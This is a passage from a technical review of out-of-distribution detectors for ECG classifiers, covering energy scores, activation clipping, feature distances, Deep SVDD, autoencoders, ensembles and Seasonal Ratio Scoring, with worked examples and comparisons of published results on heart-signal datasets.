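The detector then calculates the energy or top probability from the new logits. For example, if each logit equals one feature and $c$ is 2.5, the enlarged features (10, 5, 0) become (2.5, 2.5, 0), while the ordinary features (2, 1, 0) stay the same.

| Score | Ordinary window | Enlarged window | Window rated less familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 66.5% | 99.3% | Ordinary |
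| Energy | −2.41 | −10.01 | Ordinary |
| Top probability after clipping | 66.5% | 48.0% | Enlarged |
| Energy after clipping | −2.41 | −3.23 | Ordinary |

In this example, clipping corrects the ranking by top probability but only narrows the gap in energy. With different weights between the features and the logits, clipping could correct both.

The choice of $c$ matters a lot. Sun and colleagues set it so that a given percentage of the activations on familiar data lie below it. On a network with 1,000 image labels, the 90th percentile reduced the average FPR95 from 58% to 31% and cost about one percentage point of classification accuracy. At the 65th percentile, FPR95 rose to 75%, worse than no clipping at all. At the 10th, the classifier named the right label for only about 1% of images. (A system can avoid the loss of accuracy by using the clipped activations for the detector and the original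 ones for the classifier.)

ReAct relies on unfamiliar readings producing unusually large activations. It has almost no effect on a reading whose activations are all ordinary in size but unusual in combination. An infarction could easily produce such a reading if the training data included no infarctions but did include similar ST/T changes.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution detection*, combined energy and ReAct for ECGs. They tried clipping thresholds from the 5th to the 100th percentile and kept the one that worked best on a test set containing both familiar and unfamiliar heartbeats. A manufacturer can't do this for a disease it has no recordings of, so a threshold tuned this way probably makes the method look better than it would perform in use. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by tuning on images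 of random noise.

### "No" on every label

If a classifier gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each condition, a simpler rule is to treat a reading as unknown when every answer is "no". *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification* (Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues, 2024) describes an ECG system by Elul and colleagues that does this with ten yes-or-no classifiers.

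The rule works only if "normal" is one of the labels, since otherwise it would flag every healthy reading. It also misses unfamiliar readings that trigger any of the trained labels. If a patient has both atrial fibrillation and a rhythm the classifier wasn't trained on, the classifier outputs "yes" for atrial fibrillation, so the rule accepts the reading. The same happens if the classifier mistakes an unseen disease for a trained one, or for a normal rhythm.

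Barandas and colleagues also include a version of energy for several labels, called joint energy. It adds up one term for each label:

$$E_{\text{joint}}(x) = -\sum_i \log(1 + e^{z_i})$$

For a sigmoid output, $1 - p_i = 1/(1 + e^{z_i})$, so this equals $\sum_i \log(1 - p_i)$. If the labels are independent, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that none of them applies. Joint energy is therefore a graded form of the "no on every label" rule.

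This changes the result for the earlier window with logits of (−1, −2, −3), whose probability of having none of the diseases rose from 61% to 99.3% when its features became five times as large. Its joint energy rises from −0.49 to −0.007, so the detector correctly rates the enlarged window as less familiar. But if the logits were 1, 2 and 3, the same enlargement would lower the joint energy from −6.5 to −30, and the detector would wrongly rate the window as more familiar. The score depends on whether an unfamiliar reading falls on the "yes" or "no" side of the boundary.

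### Distance between features

Another approach is to measure how far a reading's features lie from those of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each label $c$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average:

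$$M(x) = \min_c\, (h - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$, called the covariance, accounts for features that normally vary together. For example, the interval between heartbeats and the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave usually lengthen together. Suppose they have a correlation of 0.8. A reading with both values 2 SD above average has a squared distance of 4.4, but a reading with one value 2 SD above and the other 2 SD below has a squared distance of 40. The two readings are the same ordinary distance from the average, and none of their values would stand out alone.

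This score also catches the enlarged window. If the average is (2, 1, 0) and each feature varies independently with an SD of 1, the window at (10, 5, 0) has a squared distance of 80.

The method assumes that each label's features follow a multidimensional bell curve and that all the curves have the same covariance. Lee and colleagues base this on the fact that if the features do follow such curves, the label probabilities take exactly the softmax form. The reverse isn't true, because a softmax classifier can also work well on features with other distributions. Lee and colleagues also show that assigning each image to the label with the nearest average is about as accurate as using softmax. That shows the averages are well separated, but not that the features around them are bell-shaped.

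Detectors share one covariance across labels partly because some labels have too few examples to estimate their own. According to *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019), a covariance matrix with $n$ features can't be estimated properly from fewer than $n$ examples. The "noisy" label in the AliveCor data, for example, has 46 recordings, which is too few for a network with 128 features. Pooling all the labels provides enough examples, but the shared covariance can be inaccurate for labels that vary by different amounts.

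Suppose a feature has an SD of 1 in normal rhythm and 3 in atrial fibrillation, with equal numbers of readings from each. The pooled SD is about 2.2. A reading 4 units from the normal average is 4 SDs away using the normal-rhythm SD, but only 1.8 using the pooled SD. If the detector uses a separate covariance matrix for each rhythm, its score must also include the determinant of each matrix, because a wider curve has a lower peak.

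Mahalanobis distance has had uneven results on images. Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on ten kinds of everyday object, using house numbers as the unfamiliar images. FPR95 was 68% with the top probability and 45% with the distance alone. They lowered it to 4% by slightly altering the inputs and combining distances from several layers. Sun and colleagues tested the method on a network with 1,000 labels and got an average AUROC of 0.55, which is close to chance. They attribute this to the large number of labels, which would be less of a concern for most heart classifiers.

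*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids assuming a bell curve. It rescales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training reading:

$$s(x) = \lVert u - u_{(k)} \rVert \qquad u = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The choice of $k$ determines how many similar training readings a new reading needs to count as familiar. With $k = 1$, a single noisy recording in the training data makes the detector accept similar noise. With $k = 50$, that recording no longer matters, but the detector may flag readings from a patient whose rare waveform resembles those of only a few people in the training data.

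Rescaling removes information about the length of the feature vector. The enlarged window (10, 5, 0) and the ordinary one (2, 1, 0) point in the same direction, so rescaling makes them identical and the detector would accept the enlarged window. Lunardi and colleagues use Mahalanobis++, a variant of Mahalanobis distance that rescales features in the same way and so also cannot distinguish these windows. They rescale because differences in length can make the features less bell-shaped, and doing so improved their results overall. Whether rescaling helps on a given device depends on whether the length carries useful information there.

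Distance methods have done much better than output scores on sensor data. Lunardi and colleagues used 158 time-series datasets, treating each in turn as familiar and the others as unfamiliar. With an ordinary network, single-channel data, and unfamiliar datasets from the same kind of sensor, the top probability had an average AUROC of 0.54 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.92. As in any test across datasets, differences in equipment may explain some of that success.

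Lunardi and colleagues also report an AUROC of only 0.54 for energy on a network of their own design. This network puts energy at a disadvantage because it rescales its features to length 1 before computing the logits. Gungor and colleagues, who split the labels within each dataset, also found that most output scores were unreliable. Their best results came from deep feature modelling, which describes each label's features with a few main directions of variation and measures how much of a new reading's features lies outside those directions.

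All of these scores can detect an unfamiliar reading only if the classifier's features capture what makes it unfamiliar. A network trained to separate atrial fibrillation from normal rhythm may ignore the ST segment, since it does not help with that task. A recording with a raised ST segment could then have the same features as a normal one, and no score computed from those features could tell the two apart.

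### Deep SVDD

A separate network can learn its own features for detection. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced Deep SVDD, short for Deep Support Vector Data Description. It trains a network $\phi$ to place familiar readings close to a fixed centre $c$:

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi(x_i; W) - c \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell} \lVert W^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

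Here $W$ stands for the network's weights, and the last term discourages large ones. After training, the score of a new reading is its squared distance from the centre:

$$s(x) = \lVert \phi(x; W^*) - c \rVert^2$$

If the centre is at (0, 0) and the network places a typical reading at (0.1, 0.2) and an unfamiliar one at (1, 2), their scores are 0.05 and 5. The method needs no labels or unfamiliar examples. It also doesn't have to store the training data, which helps on a small device. A nearest-neighbour detector that stores 128 features for each of PTB-XL's roughly 17,000 training recordings would need about nine megabytes for the features alone.

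The easiest way for the network to minimise the training distance is to output the centre $c$ for every input. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse, and it gives every reading, familiar or not, a score of zero. They prove that this can happen if training can move the centre or if the network has bias terms (constants added in its layers). They therefore leave out the bias terms and fix the centre at the untrained network's average output.

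A milder form of the same problem can remain. Training rewards the network for ignoring anything that varies among familiar readings, because variation moves those readings away from the centre. If the training recordings include many different ST levels, the network may learn to ignore the ST level and place readings from a new infarction near the centre. This seems a particular risk when one centre represents several diseases, as in the detectors of Ibrahim and colleagues.

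### Models of the signal

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a signal $x$ into a shorter code and then tries to rebuild it. Its score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt signal $\hat{x}$:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

The method assumes that a compressed code detailed enough to rebuild familiar signals will be too limited to rebuild unfamiliar ones. Ruff and colleagues point out that the right amount of compression is hard to choose. With no compression, the network can copy every signal perfectly, so all readings score zero. If the compression is extreme, the network rebuilds every signal as roughly the average one, which is a poor match for many familiar readings too.

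An autoencoder that compresses signals well can still give unfamiliar ones low scores. Suppose each signal consists of two numbers that are always equal in the training data, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). The autoencoder can store their average and rebuild both numbers from it. It gives (1, −1) a high score because it rebuilds the signal as (0, 0), for a squared error of 2. But it rebuilds (50, 50) with no error, even though nothing in the training data came near 50, because the average is enough to rebuild any pair of equal numbers.

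Belkhouja and colleagues found the same problem in real time series. They trained autoencoders on six datasets and tested them on brain recordings from a different one. Only two of the six had the high errors the method relies on.

Ibrahim and colleagues test three variations on this idea. A variational autoencoder also keeps its codes close to a simple distribution. Masked anomaly detection replaces part of the signal with random values and measures how well a network restores it. It does this one time step at a time, which takes 512 evaluations per window. A diffusion model adds noise to the signal, then gradually removes the noise. All three score a reading by its reconstruction error, so they can accept an unfamiliar signal that is easy to reconstruct.

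A normalizing flow estimates the probability density instead. It is a reversible network $g$ that turns signals into points from a simple distribution, usually a bell curve in many dimensions. The density of a signal follows from the density $p_Z$ of its point and the amount by which $g$ stretches the space around it:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(g(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x} \right|$$

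The score is $-\log p(x)$. Density depends on how the data are represented, and high density doesn't guarantee that a signal is typical. Suppose familiar windows consist of 512 independent values, each from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. The densest window is all zeros, but familiar windows practically never look like that. Their scores average 256 higher than the all-zero window's score, with an SD of only 16. A detector that flags only low densities would therefore accept the all-zero window, even though its score is 16 SD below the familiar average.

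The example shows how an unusually smooth signal could get a high density, although heartbeats aren't independent noise and a flow that had learned their structure well should reject a flat trace. Belkhouja and colleagues cite earlier findings that deep density models can assign high densities to unfamiliar data. Flagging readings that score above or below the usual range would catch the all-zero window, but it would still miss unfamiliar readings that score within that range.

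### Disagreement between classifiers

The last of the general approaches compares several versions of a classifier. A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout runs each reading through one trained network several times, switching off random units each time. Either method produces $T$ sets of probabilities for each reading. The assumption is that training makes the versions agree on familiar readings, while they may differ on unfamiliar ones.

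Ibrahim and colleagues measure the disagreement by mutual information. Let $q_{\ell}^{(t)}$ be the probability that version $t$ gives to label $\ell$, and let $\operatorname{mean}_t$ stand for the average over all $T$ versions. The score is

$$I(x) = \sum_{\ell} \Big( H\big(\operatorname{mean}_t\, q_{\ell}^{(t)}\big) - \operatorname{mean}_t\, H\big(q_{\ell}^{(t)}\big) \Big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no answer is:

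$$H(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Entropy is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and highest when $p$ is 0.5. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The score is the entropy of the versions' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. This difference is the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the versions.

For example, suppose two versions give atrial fibrillation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each version has an entropy of 0.33, so the score is 0.37 nats after rounding. If both versions give 0.5, they are very uncertain but agree completely, and the score is zero. If both give 0.99, the score is also zero, however strange the input. (Barandas and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, which turns 0.37 nats into 0.53 bits. Thresholds from the two papers are therefore not interchangeable.)

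Versions trained on the same data can easily make the same mistake. The earlier classifier for atrial fibrillation used the average change $v$ between successive beat intervals, and its logit was $(v - 80)/20$. Suppose a second and third training run put the boundary at 90 and 70 instead of 80. For a familiar window at 80, these two versions give probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62, a disagreement of 0.03 nats. For the loose electrode at 300, both give more than 0.9999, and the disagreement is about 0.000002 nats. A detector that relies on this disagreement would rate the loose electrode as far more familiar than the borderline window.

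Neural networks are less uniform than these one-line formulas, so their outputs may differ more on unfamiliar readings. But their architecture and training limit how much they differ. If every version has learned that irregular beats mean atrial fibrillation, they will all label noise that produces irregular beats as atrial fibrillation.

Measuring disagreement also takes a lot of computation. A monitor must run every version of the classifier before it can reject a reading, while a separate detector can reject one before the classifier runs. Suppose the separate detector takes as much computation as one run of the classifier and rejects 10% of readings. The average computation per reading is then equivalent to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 classifier runs, compared with 10 for Monte Carlo dropout with ten repetitions.

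### Seasonal Ratio Scoring

Most of these methods come from work on images. Belkhouja and colleagues designed Seasonal Ratio Scoring specifically for time series. Their idea is that every label has a characteristic pattern, such as the shape of a normal heartbeat, and that each reading is this pattern plus a remainder:

$$x = S_y + r$$

Here $S_y$ is the pattern of label $y$ and $r$ is the remainder. The method finds the pattern by joining all the training windows of a label end to end and applying a standard procedure that separates a repeating shape from slow trends and irregular noise. The pattern is as long as a window and stays fixed after training.

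The method then trains two conditional variational autoencoders, which estimate how probable a signal is for a given label. One learns from the original windows and the other from the remainders. The score is the ratio of their estimates:

$$SR(x, y) = \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(r \mid y)}$$

Belkhouja and colleagues calculate this ratio for the training data and accept values within $\lambda$ standard deviations of the mean, from $\mu - \lambda\sigma$ to $\mu + \lambda\sigma$. They choose the $\lambda$ that gives the best detection accuracy on validation data. For each new reading, the classifier predicts a label, and the software subtracts that label's pattern from the reading and computes the ratio with the two autoencoders. The detector flags the reading if the ratio falls outside the interval.

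Subtracting a fixed pattern works only if the readings line up with it. In heart recordings they usually don't, because windows start at different points in the heartbeat and heart rates differ. If the pattern is built from many unaligned windows, the peaks of some coincide with the gaps of others, and the pattern may be nearly flat.

Belkhouja and colleagues therefore align each window with dynamic time warping, an algorithm that matches the time steps of two signals even when one runs faster than the other. They look for the longest matching stretch and use it to choose one of three changes:

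- If one time step in the window matches several in the pattern, they repeat that step.
- If several steps match one, they replace them with their average.
- If a run of steps matches one to one but at a different time, they shift the window.

Alignment improved AUROC in about half of the tests. It seems best suited to windows with a single beat or gesture. A ten-second window of atrial fibrillation contains a dozen or more beats at irregular intervals, so no single stretch or shift can line them all up with a fixed pattern.

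### Why the exact ratio is always one

The reasoning behind the ratio has a more basic problem. Belkhouja and colleagues first write the probability of a reading as a product:

$$p(x \mid y) = p(r \mid y)\, p(S_y \mid y)$$

They argue that $p(S_y \mid y)$ equals 1 for familiar readings because every reading with label $y$ contains the pattern $S_y$. The two probabilities in the ratio are then equal, so the ratio is 1. An unfamiliar reading belongs to none of the labels, so they conclude that neither $p(S_y \mid y)$ nor the ratio equals 1.

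But $S_y$ doesn't depend on the reading. Belkhouja and colleagues themselves describe it as a deterministic pattern and not a random variable, and the detector subtracts the same stored pattern whether a reading is familiar or not. For a given label, the remainder is therefore just the original signal shifted by a constant. Shifting a distribution moves its densities without changing them, so if $p_x$ and $p_r$ are the exact densities of the training windows and their remainders,

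$$p_r(r \mid y) = p_x(r + S_y \mid y) = p_x(x \mid y)$$

for every possible $x$. The exact ratio is 1 for all readings, familiar or not.

For example, suppose the one-dimensional readings of a label follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and an SD of 1, and the pattern is 5. The remainders then follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. A typical reading of 6 has a density of 0.242, and so does its remainder of 1. A very unusual reading of 9 has a density of 0.00013, and so does its remainder of 4. Dividing each reading's density by its remainder's density gives 1 for both, even though the reading's density alone distinguishes them. Aligning the window first doesn't help, because the detector still subtracts a fixed pattern from the aligned signal.

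The method can separate readings only because its two autoencoders are imperfect. If they overestimate the log density by $\varepsilon_x$ and $\varepsilon_r$, the ratio becomes

$$SR(x, y) = e^{\varepsilon_x - \varepsilon_r}$$

Both models' errors may be larger far from the training data, where neither had examples to learn from. If so, the score measures disagreement between two models of the same distribution, much like an ensemble with two members. This would also explain why unfamiliar readings can have ratios above or below the usual range. It would also mean that making both models more accurate would eventually make the detector useless.

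With alignment, Belkhouja and colleagues' method had the highest AUROC in 70% of tests against datasets of the same general type and 73% of tests against other types. They also found that readings lie close to their label's pattern. This supports the assumption that labels have patterns, but it doesn't show whether the ratio is informative, because the cancellation happens for any fixed pattern.

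The probability of the original signal, without the ratio, sometimes did well too. On brain recordings of hand movements, it had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 against similar datasets, compared with 0.75 for the unaligned ratio and 0.90 for the aligned one. A useful control would train two autoencoders on the original windows and compare their estimates without subtracting any pattern. If that worked equally well, the method would not need the pattern or the decomposition step, which Gungor and colleagues criticise for requiring a lot of computation.

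The published equation also doesn't match the published algorithm. The equation divides one likelihood by the other, but the algorithm divides their logarithms, which can rank readings differently. Suppose the log-likelihoods of a signal and its remainder are −100 and −90 for reading A, and −1,000 and −980 for reading B.

| | Ratio of likelihoods (equation) | Ratio of log-likelihoods (algorithm) |
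|---|---|---|
| Reading A | $e^{-10}$ | 1.11 |
| Reading B | $e^{-20}$ | 1.02 |

By the equation, B is farther from the ideal value of 1. By the algorithm, A is.

The algorithm's version also depends on the unit of measurement. Recording a 512-step window in microvolts instead of millivolts divides its density by 1,000 for every step, which lowers both log-likelihoods by about 3,537. Reading A's score would fall from 1.11 to 1.003 for the same heartbeat, while the ratio in the equation would not change. Densities can also be greater than 1, so a log-likelihood can be zero or positive, and the algorithm may divide by a number close to zero and give an ordinary reading an enormous score. Subtracting the log-likelihoods would avoid these problems and match the equation, but the exact difference would still be zero for every reading.

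## How well detectors work on heart signals

In published tests, detectors recognise unusable signals almost perfectly but often miss diseases that were absent from the training data. A detector can reach an AUROC above 0.9 on unfamiliar readings from other datasets and do much worse on a new disease recorded with the same equipment.

### Unseen diseases and unusable signals

The most direct evidence comes from two studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, from October 2025 and November 2026. In both, the researchers withhold one of PTB-XL's four disease groups at a time. When infarction is the unseen disease, for example, they remove every recording labelled with infarction from the training data, including those that also show a trained disease, but keep such recordings in the test data. In a separate test on BUT QDB, detectors trained on readable signals have to pick out unusable windows in other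 people's recordings.

In the 2025 study, Ibrahim and colleagues compared six detectors that run separately from the classifier. They tried 100 designs of each, all small enough for a low-power chip. In 2026, they added two methods that measure disagreement between versions of the classifier, and dropped diffusion models because none of the designs they tried fitted in the chip's memory. Diffusion had done worst in 2025, with an AUROC of 0.52 for unseen infarction. The table gives the 2026 AUROCs, each averaged over five training runs, with the highest in each column in bold.

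| Detector | Hypertrophy | Conduction disturbance | ST/T change | Infarction | Unusable signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.78 | **0.77** | 0.66 | 0.67 | **0.99** |
| Masked anomaly detection | **0.81** | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Normalizing flow | **0.81** | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 | **0.99** |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.58 | **0.99** |
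| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.68 | **0.74** | **0.71** | not tested |
| Deep ensemble | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.69 | not tested |

The two disagreement methods have no result for unusable signals because they need a classifier that separates at least two categories, and BUT QDB has only one, "readable", once the unusable windows are withheld.

The best detector depends on the disease. Monte Carlo dropout is best at detecting unseen ST/T changes and infarction but among the worst for hypertrophy. A manufacturer doesn't know which unseen disease will turn up, so the average over all four may matter more than the score for any one. The top five methods have similar averages, between 0.70 and 0.73. Combining a model of the signal with a measure of disagreement might cover more diseases, but it would use more energy.

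AUROC makes these results look better than they would be in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues don't report FPR95, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that familiar and unfamiliar scores follow bell curves with the same spread. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar recordings, a detector with an AUROC of 0.81 would then catch about 34% of unseen hypertrophy. The same calculation gives 27% for conduction disturbances, 23% for ST/T changes and 19% for infarction. For unusable signals, where the AUROC is 0.99, it gives about 95%.

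Ibrahim and colleagues warn against concluding that noise is easier to detect than disease, because the two tests differ in dataset, number of leads, preprocessing and definition of an anomaly. The noise test also compares extremes, since its unusable windows contain stretches where even the QRS complexes are lost. Still, some of the gap between the two results is probably real, because losing its tallest spikes changes a signal far more than a slightly raised ST segment does.

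The autoencoders do nearly as well as the best methods on hypertrophy but poorly on the other diseases, possibly because their score is a squared error, which grows with the height of the signal. If a network reconstructs two heartbeats with the same proportional error, and one is 1.5 times as tall, the taller beat gets 2.25 times the squared error. Left ventricular hypertrophy, unlike infarction, makes the QRS complex taller, so an autoencoder could detect some of it just by responding to height, unless the preprocessing scales every recording to the same size.

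All the figures in the table are somewhat too high, because each comes from whichever of many designs scored best on the test data. Repeated training runs usually gave AUROCs within about 0.01 of each other, but they all used the same patients. A different group of patients could change the AUROCs by more than that and easily reverse the order of methods that are 0.01 apart.

### Why a withheld disease can still look familiar

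Withholding a label removes the recordings that carry it, but other recordings may still show the same shapes. A thickened left ventricle, for example, often lowers the ST segment and turns the T wave upside down. Someone labelling such a recording may write only "hypertrophy", since the thickening explains the other changes. If the researchers then withhold the label for ST/T changes, this recording stays in the training data. The detector learns to treat a low ST segment as familiar, and it later accepts a recording from a patient whose ST segment is low for another reason.

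Hypertrophy often alters the ST segment, but an ST/T change doesn't usually make the QRS complex taller or wider. Withholding hypertrophy should therefore remove most of the very tall QRS complexes from training, while withholding ST/T changes leaves many altered ST segments in the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) thought this explained most of the difference between the diseases.

In their newer results, both disagreement methods detect ST/T changes more easily than the other three diseases. This complicates the explanation that familiar shapes left in the training data make these recordings hard for any method to detect.

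The overlap may hinder detectors that model the signal and help those that compare several versions of a classifier. A patient with a low ST segment but a QRS complex of normal height has part of the pattern of hypertrophy. Both features appear in the training recordings, so a model of the signal may accept the recording. The classifiers, however, may differ on whether part of the pattern is enough to diagnose hypertrophy, and that disagreement raises the score. This explanation is speculative, but it could be tested directly by measuring the ST segment in every training recording, removing those with abnormal values whatever their label, and checking whether the signal-based detectors improve.

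A low AUROC for a withheld disease might mean that the detector is poor, or that the training data partly covered the disease. A disease entirely absent from the training data might therefore be easier to detect than these tests suggest. But new diseases tend to resemble familiar ones, so this overlap is arguably realistic.

### A filter in front of the classifier

A detector that runs before the classifier acts as a filter, and it can save energy because the classifier skips the windows it rejects. If the filter in this two-stage system rejects a share $r$ of windows, the average energy per window is

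$$E = E_{\text{filter}} + (1 - r)\,E_{\text{classifier}}$$

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, with $K$ classifier runs per window, use $K \times E_{\text{classifier}}$ however many windows they reject. The filter is cheaper than they are whenever

$$\frac{E_{\text{filter}}}{E_{\text{classifier}}} < K - 1 + r$$

Compared with running the classifier ten times on each reading, a filter that rejects 22% of readings saves energy as long as it uses less than 9.22 times the energy of one run.

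Ibrahim and colleagues tested such a system with Deep SVDD as the filter. They again withheld one disease at a time from PTB-XL, and added one to ten seconds of electrode-motion noise to about 16.5% of the validation and test recordings. They counted a decision as correct if the system rejected a recording with noise or an unseen disease, or if it accepted a suitable recording and got all four remaining labels right.

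The filter improved on classifying everything by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points, similar to the gain of up to 21.0 points in the 2025 study. The next table compares the three approaches in 2026, each at the threshold that gave it the most correct decisions. All three used the smallest classifier on an ordinary processor. Energy is in millijoules (mJ) per ten-second window.

| Unseen disease | Rejected by filter | Correct: filter / dropout / ensemble | Energy: filter / dropout / ensemble |
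|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 22.0% | 65.0% / 60.1% / 63.0% | 6.99 / 52.53 / 17.51 |
| Conduction disturbance | 28.0% | 65.1% / 60.9% / 63.3% | 6.76 / 52.53 / 17.51 |
| ST/T change | 29.5% | 61.6% / 62.8% / 62.4% | 5.43 / 52.53 / 8.76 |
| Infarction | 35.0% | 62.6% / 62.5% / 61.6% | 1.93 / 52.53 / 8.76 |

The filter's advantage is clearer in energy use than in accuracy. In the infarction test, it makes about as many correct decisions as dropout with less than 4% of the energy. Over a day of 8,640 windows, dropout would use about 454 joules and the two-stage system between 17 and 60. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a wireless ECG patch that runs entirely on one milliwatt, or 86 joules a day, about a fifth of what dropout would use.

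The gap is smaller on hardware with a neural processing unit, a part of the chip designed for this kind of calculation. With one, the two-stage system uses about 8.3 joules a day in the hypertrophy test, compared with 11.1 for the ensemble. Two of the four researchers work for NXP, which makes the chip. The study leaves out methods that estimate uncertainty in a single classifier run, which could use less energy than any of those it includes.

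The filter does not usually save energy compared with running the classifier once on every window. The small classifier uses about 1.75 mJ per run, a figure obtained by dividing the 52.53 mJ for 30 runs. The hypertrophy filter alone uses about 5.6 mJ, so the two-stage system uses four times as much energy as classification alone. The infarction filter is much smaller, and the two-stage system there uses about 10% more. With the largest classifier, which uses roughly 18.4 mJ per run, the same small filter cuts total energy by almost a third. A filter therefore saves energy only if it is small, the classifier is large and many windows are unsuitable.

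The gain in correct decisions combines the effects of rejecting noisy recordings and rejecting unseen diseases. Without a filter, every noisy recording counts as an error, so a filter that caught all the noisy recordings and nothing else would gain about 16.5 points, which is within the observed range. Since Deep SVDD is much better at detecting unusable signals than unseen diseases, most of the improvement could come from rejecting noise. Reporting the two gains separately would show how much the filter helps with unseen diseases.

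The filter missed some unsuitable recordings. Hypertrophy appears in about 12% of PTB-XL, so with the added noise, roughly 27% of the test recordings should have been unsuitable. The filter rejected 22%, so even if every rejection was correct, about a sixth of the unsuitable recordings still reached the classifier.

A larger problem is that Ibrahim and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing the test results. They tried every possible rejection rate and reported the best one, which a manufacturer couldn't do without labels for its users' future recordings. They also chose the filter designs using results from the earlier experiment on the same test patients. They acknowledge both problems. Applying the same rule to all three methods makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how well any of them would do with a threshold chosen in advance.

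The recordings are also hospital ECGs, and the researchers reused two channels of recorded noise across all twelve leads. A single-lead patch would give the filter much less information about an infarction, which may be visible from only some directions. Noise from daily life is also more varied, although results on BUT QDB suggest that detectors can handle much of it.

### How the choice of test changes the result

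Tests on time series in general show how much the choice of unfamiliar readings matters. Lunardi and colleagues developed HyperTF, which learns separate features from a signal's shape over time and from its frequencies, then measures how far a new reading's features lie from familiar ones. They used entire other datasets as the unfamiliar readings. Even when those datasets came from the same general type of sensor, HyperTF reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on single-channel data and 0.98 on multichannel data, with an FPR95 of 13% and 6%, respectively.

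Gungor and colleagues used 13 datasets, none of them ECG, and held out half the labels in each. They also tried different ways of altering the training data to make the learned features more robust. The best of these gave an average AUROC of 0.63.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because 0.63 is an average over many detectors, some poor, on some of the datasets, while 0.94 and 0.98 are for a single strong method. But there are good reasons to expect whole-dataset tests to be easier.

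Differences in equipment can show which dataset a reading came from, and preparing the data can add further clues to its source. A network needs inputs of a fixed length, so Lunardi and colleagues stretch or squeeze every unfamiliar signal to the length of the familiar ones. Signals in one of their ECG datasets have 82 time steps, while those in another have 1,639. Stretching the short signals to the longer length puts about 20 steps on a straight line between each pair of neighboring original values. A detector could flag these signals for being too smooth without responding to the heartbeat.

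The researchers also repeat existing channels when an unfamiliar signal has too few. A detector trained on signals whose channels always differ could then flag any signal with two identical channels.

Such clues help only if they affect the score, which may be why the classifier's top probability still did badly in Lunardi and colleagues' test.

Two separately reported tests would be better for a heart monitor, one with new diseases recorded on the familiar device and one with familiar diseases recorded on a new device. The detector should flag most readings in the first test. In the second, a high flag rate would be a problem if the classifier still works on the new device.

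Two studies from 2021 helped establish the field. Vranken and colleagues compared several ways of estimating a classifier's uncertainty and found that ensembles were among the best on both familiar and unfamiliar ECGs. Elul and colleagues built a system of ten yes-or-no classifiers that treats a rhythm as unknown when all ten outputs are "no". According to Barandas and colleagues, the system could in principle report several rhythms at once, but Elul's team didn't test it on datasets whose recordings have several labels.

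Barandas and colleagues studied that problem in 2024. They trained classifiers with nine labels on Chinese hospital recordings, then tested them on unseen diseases using German recordings from PTB-XL. Of these, 2,214 showed infarction and 1,553 showed hypertrophy, and none carried any of the trained labels. Ensembles of 15 networks achieved the best AUROC, 0.79 for both diseases. For infarction, this is higher than the 0.71 that Ibrahim and colleagues later found within PTB-XL. Part of the difference may come from the change of country and equipment, since every familiar recording was Chinese and every unseen one was German.

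Barandas and colleagues also set a threshold that rejected 15% of the training data, then applied it to several test sets.

| Test recordings | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Chinese, trained labels | 21% |
| German, a mixture of trained and untrained labels | 32% |
| American, a mixture of trained and untrained labels | 38% |
| German, unseen infarction only | 63% |
| German, unseen hypertrophy only | 67% |

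The system clearly responds to the unseen diseases, since it rejected recordings of them at about twice the rate of the mixed German recordings. But it accepted more than a third of the unseen infarctions at a threshold that rejected a fifth of the familiar recordings. The mixed German and American sets don't isolate the effect of new equipment on rejection, because many of their recordings also include an unknown disease. German recordings with only the labels used in training would have been a useful control.

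The scores designed specifically for unfamiliar inputs did surprisingly badly. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.61 for infarction and 0.57 for hypertrophy, compared with averages of about 0.9 in Lunardi and colleagues' tests against the same type of sensor. Using different datasets therefore doesn't guarantee a high score. Barandas and colleagues gave all their recordings the same sampling rate, length and filter, which probably removed many of the clues that make other cross-dataset tests easy.

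### Tests on single heartbeats

Yu and colleagues tested energy with clipped activations on individual heartbeats instead of ten-second recordings, and their results ranged from excellent to useless. They withheld two kinds of beat at a time from the MIT-BIH database, and one kind from INCART, a database of 75 recordings. They never put beats from the same recording in both the training and test sets.

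| Database and unseen beats in the test | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH: right bundle branch block, with a few early atrial beats | 0.97 | 6% |
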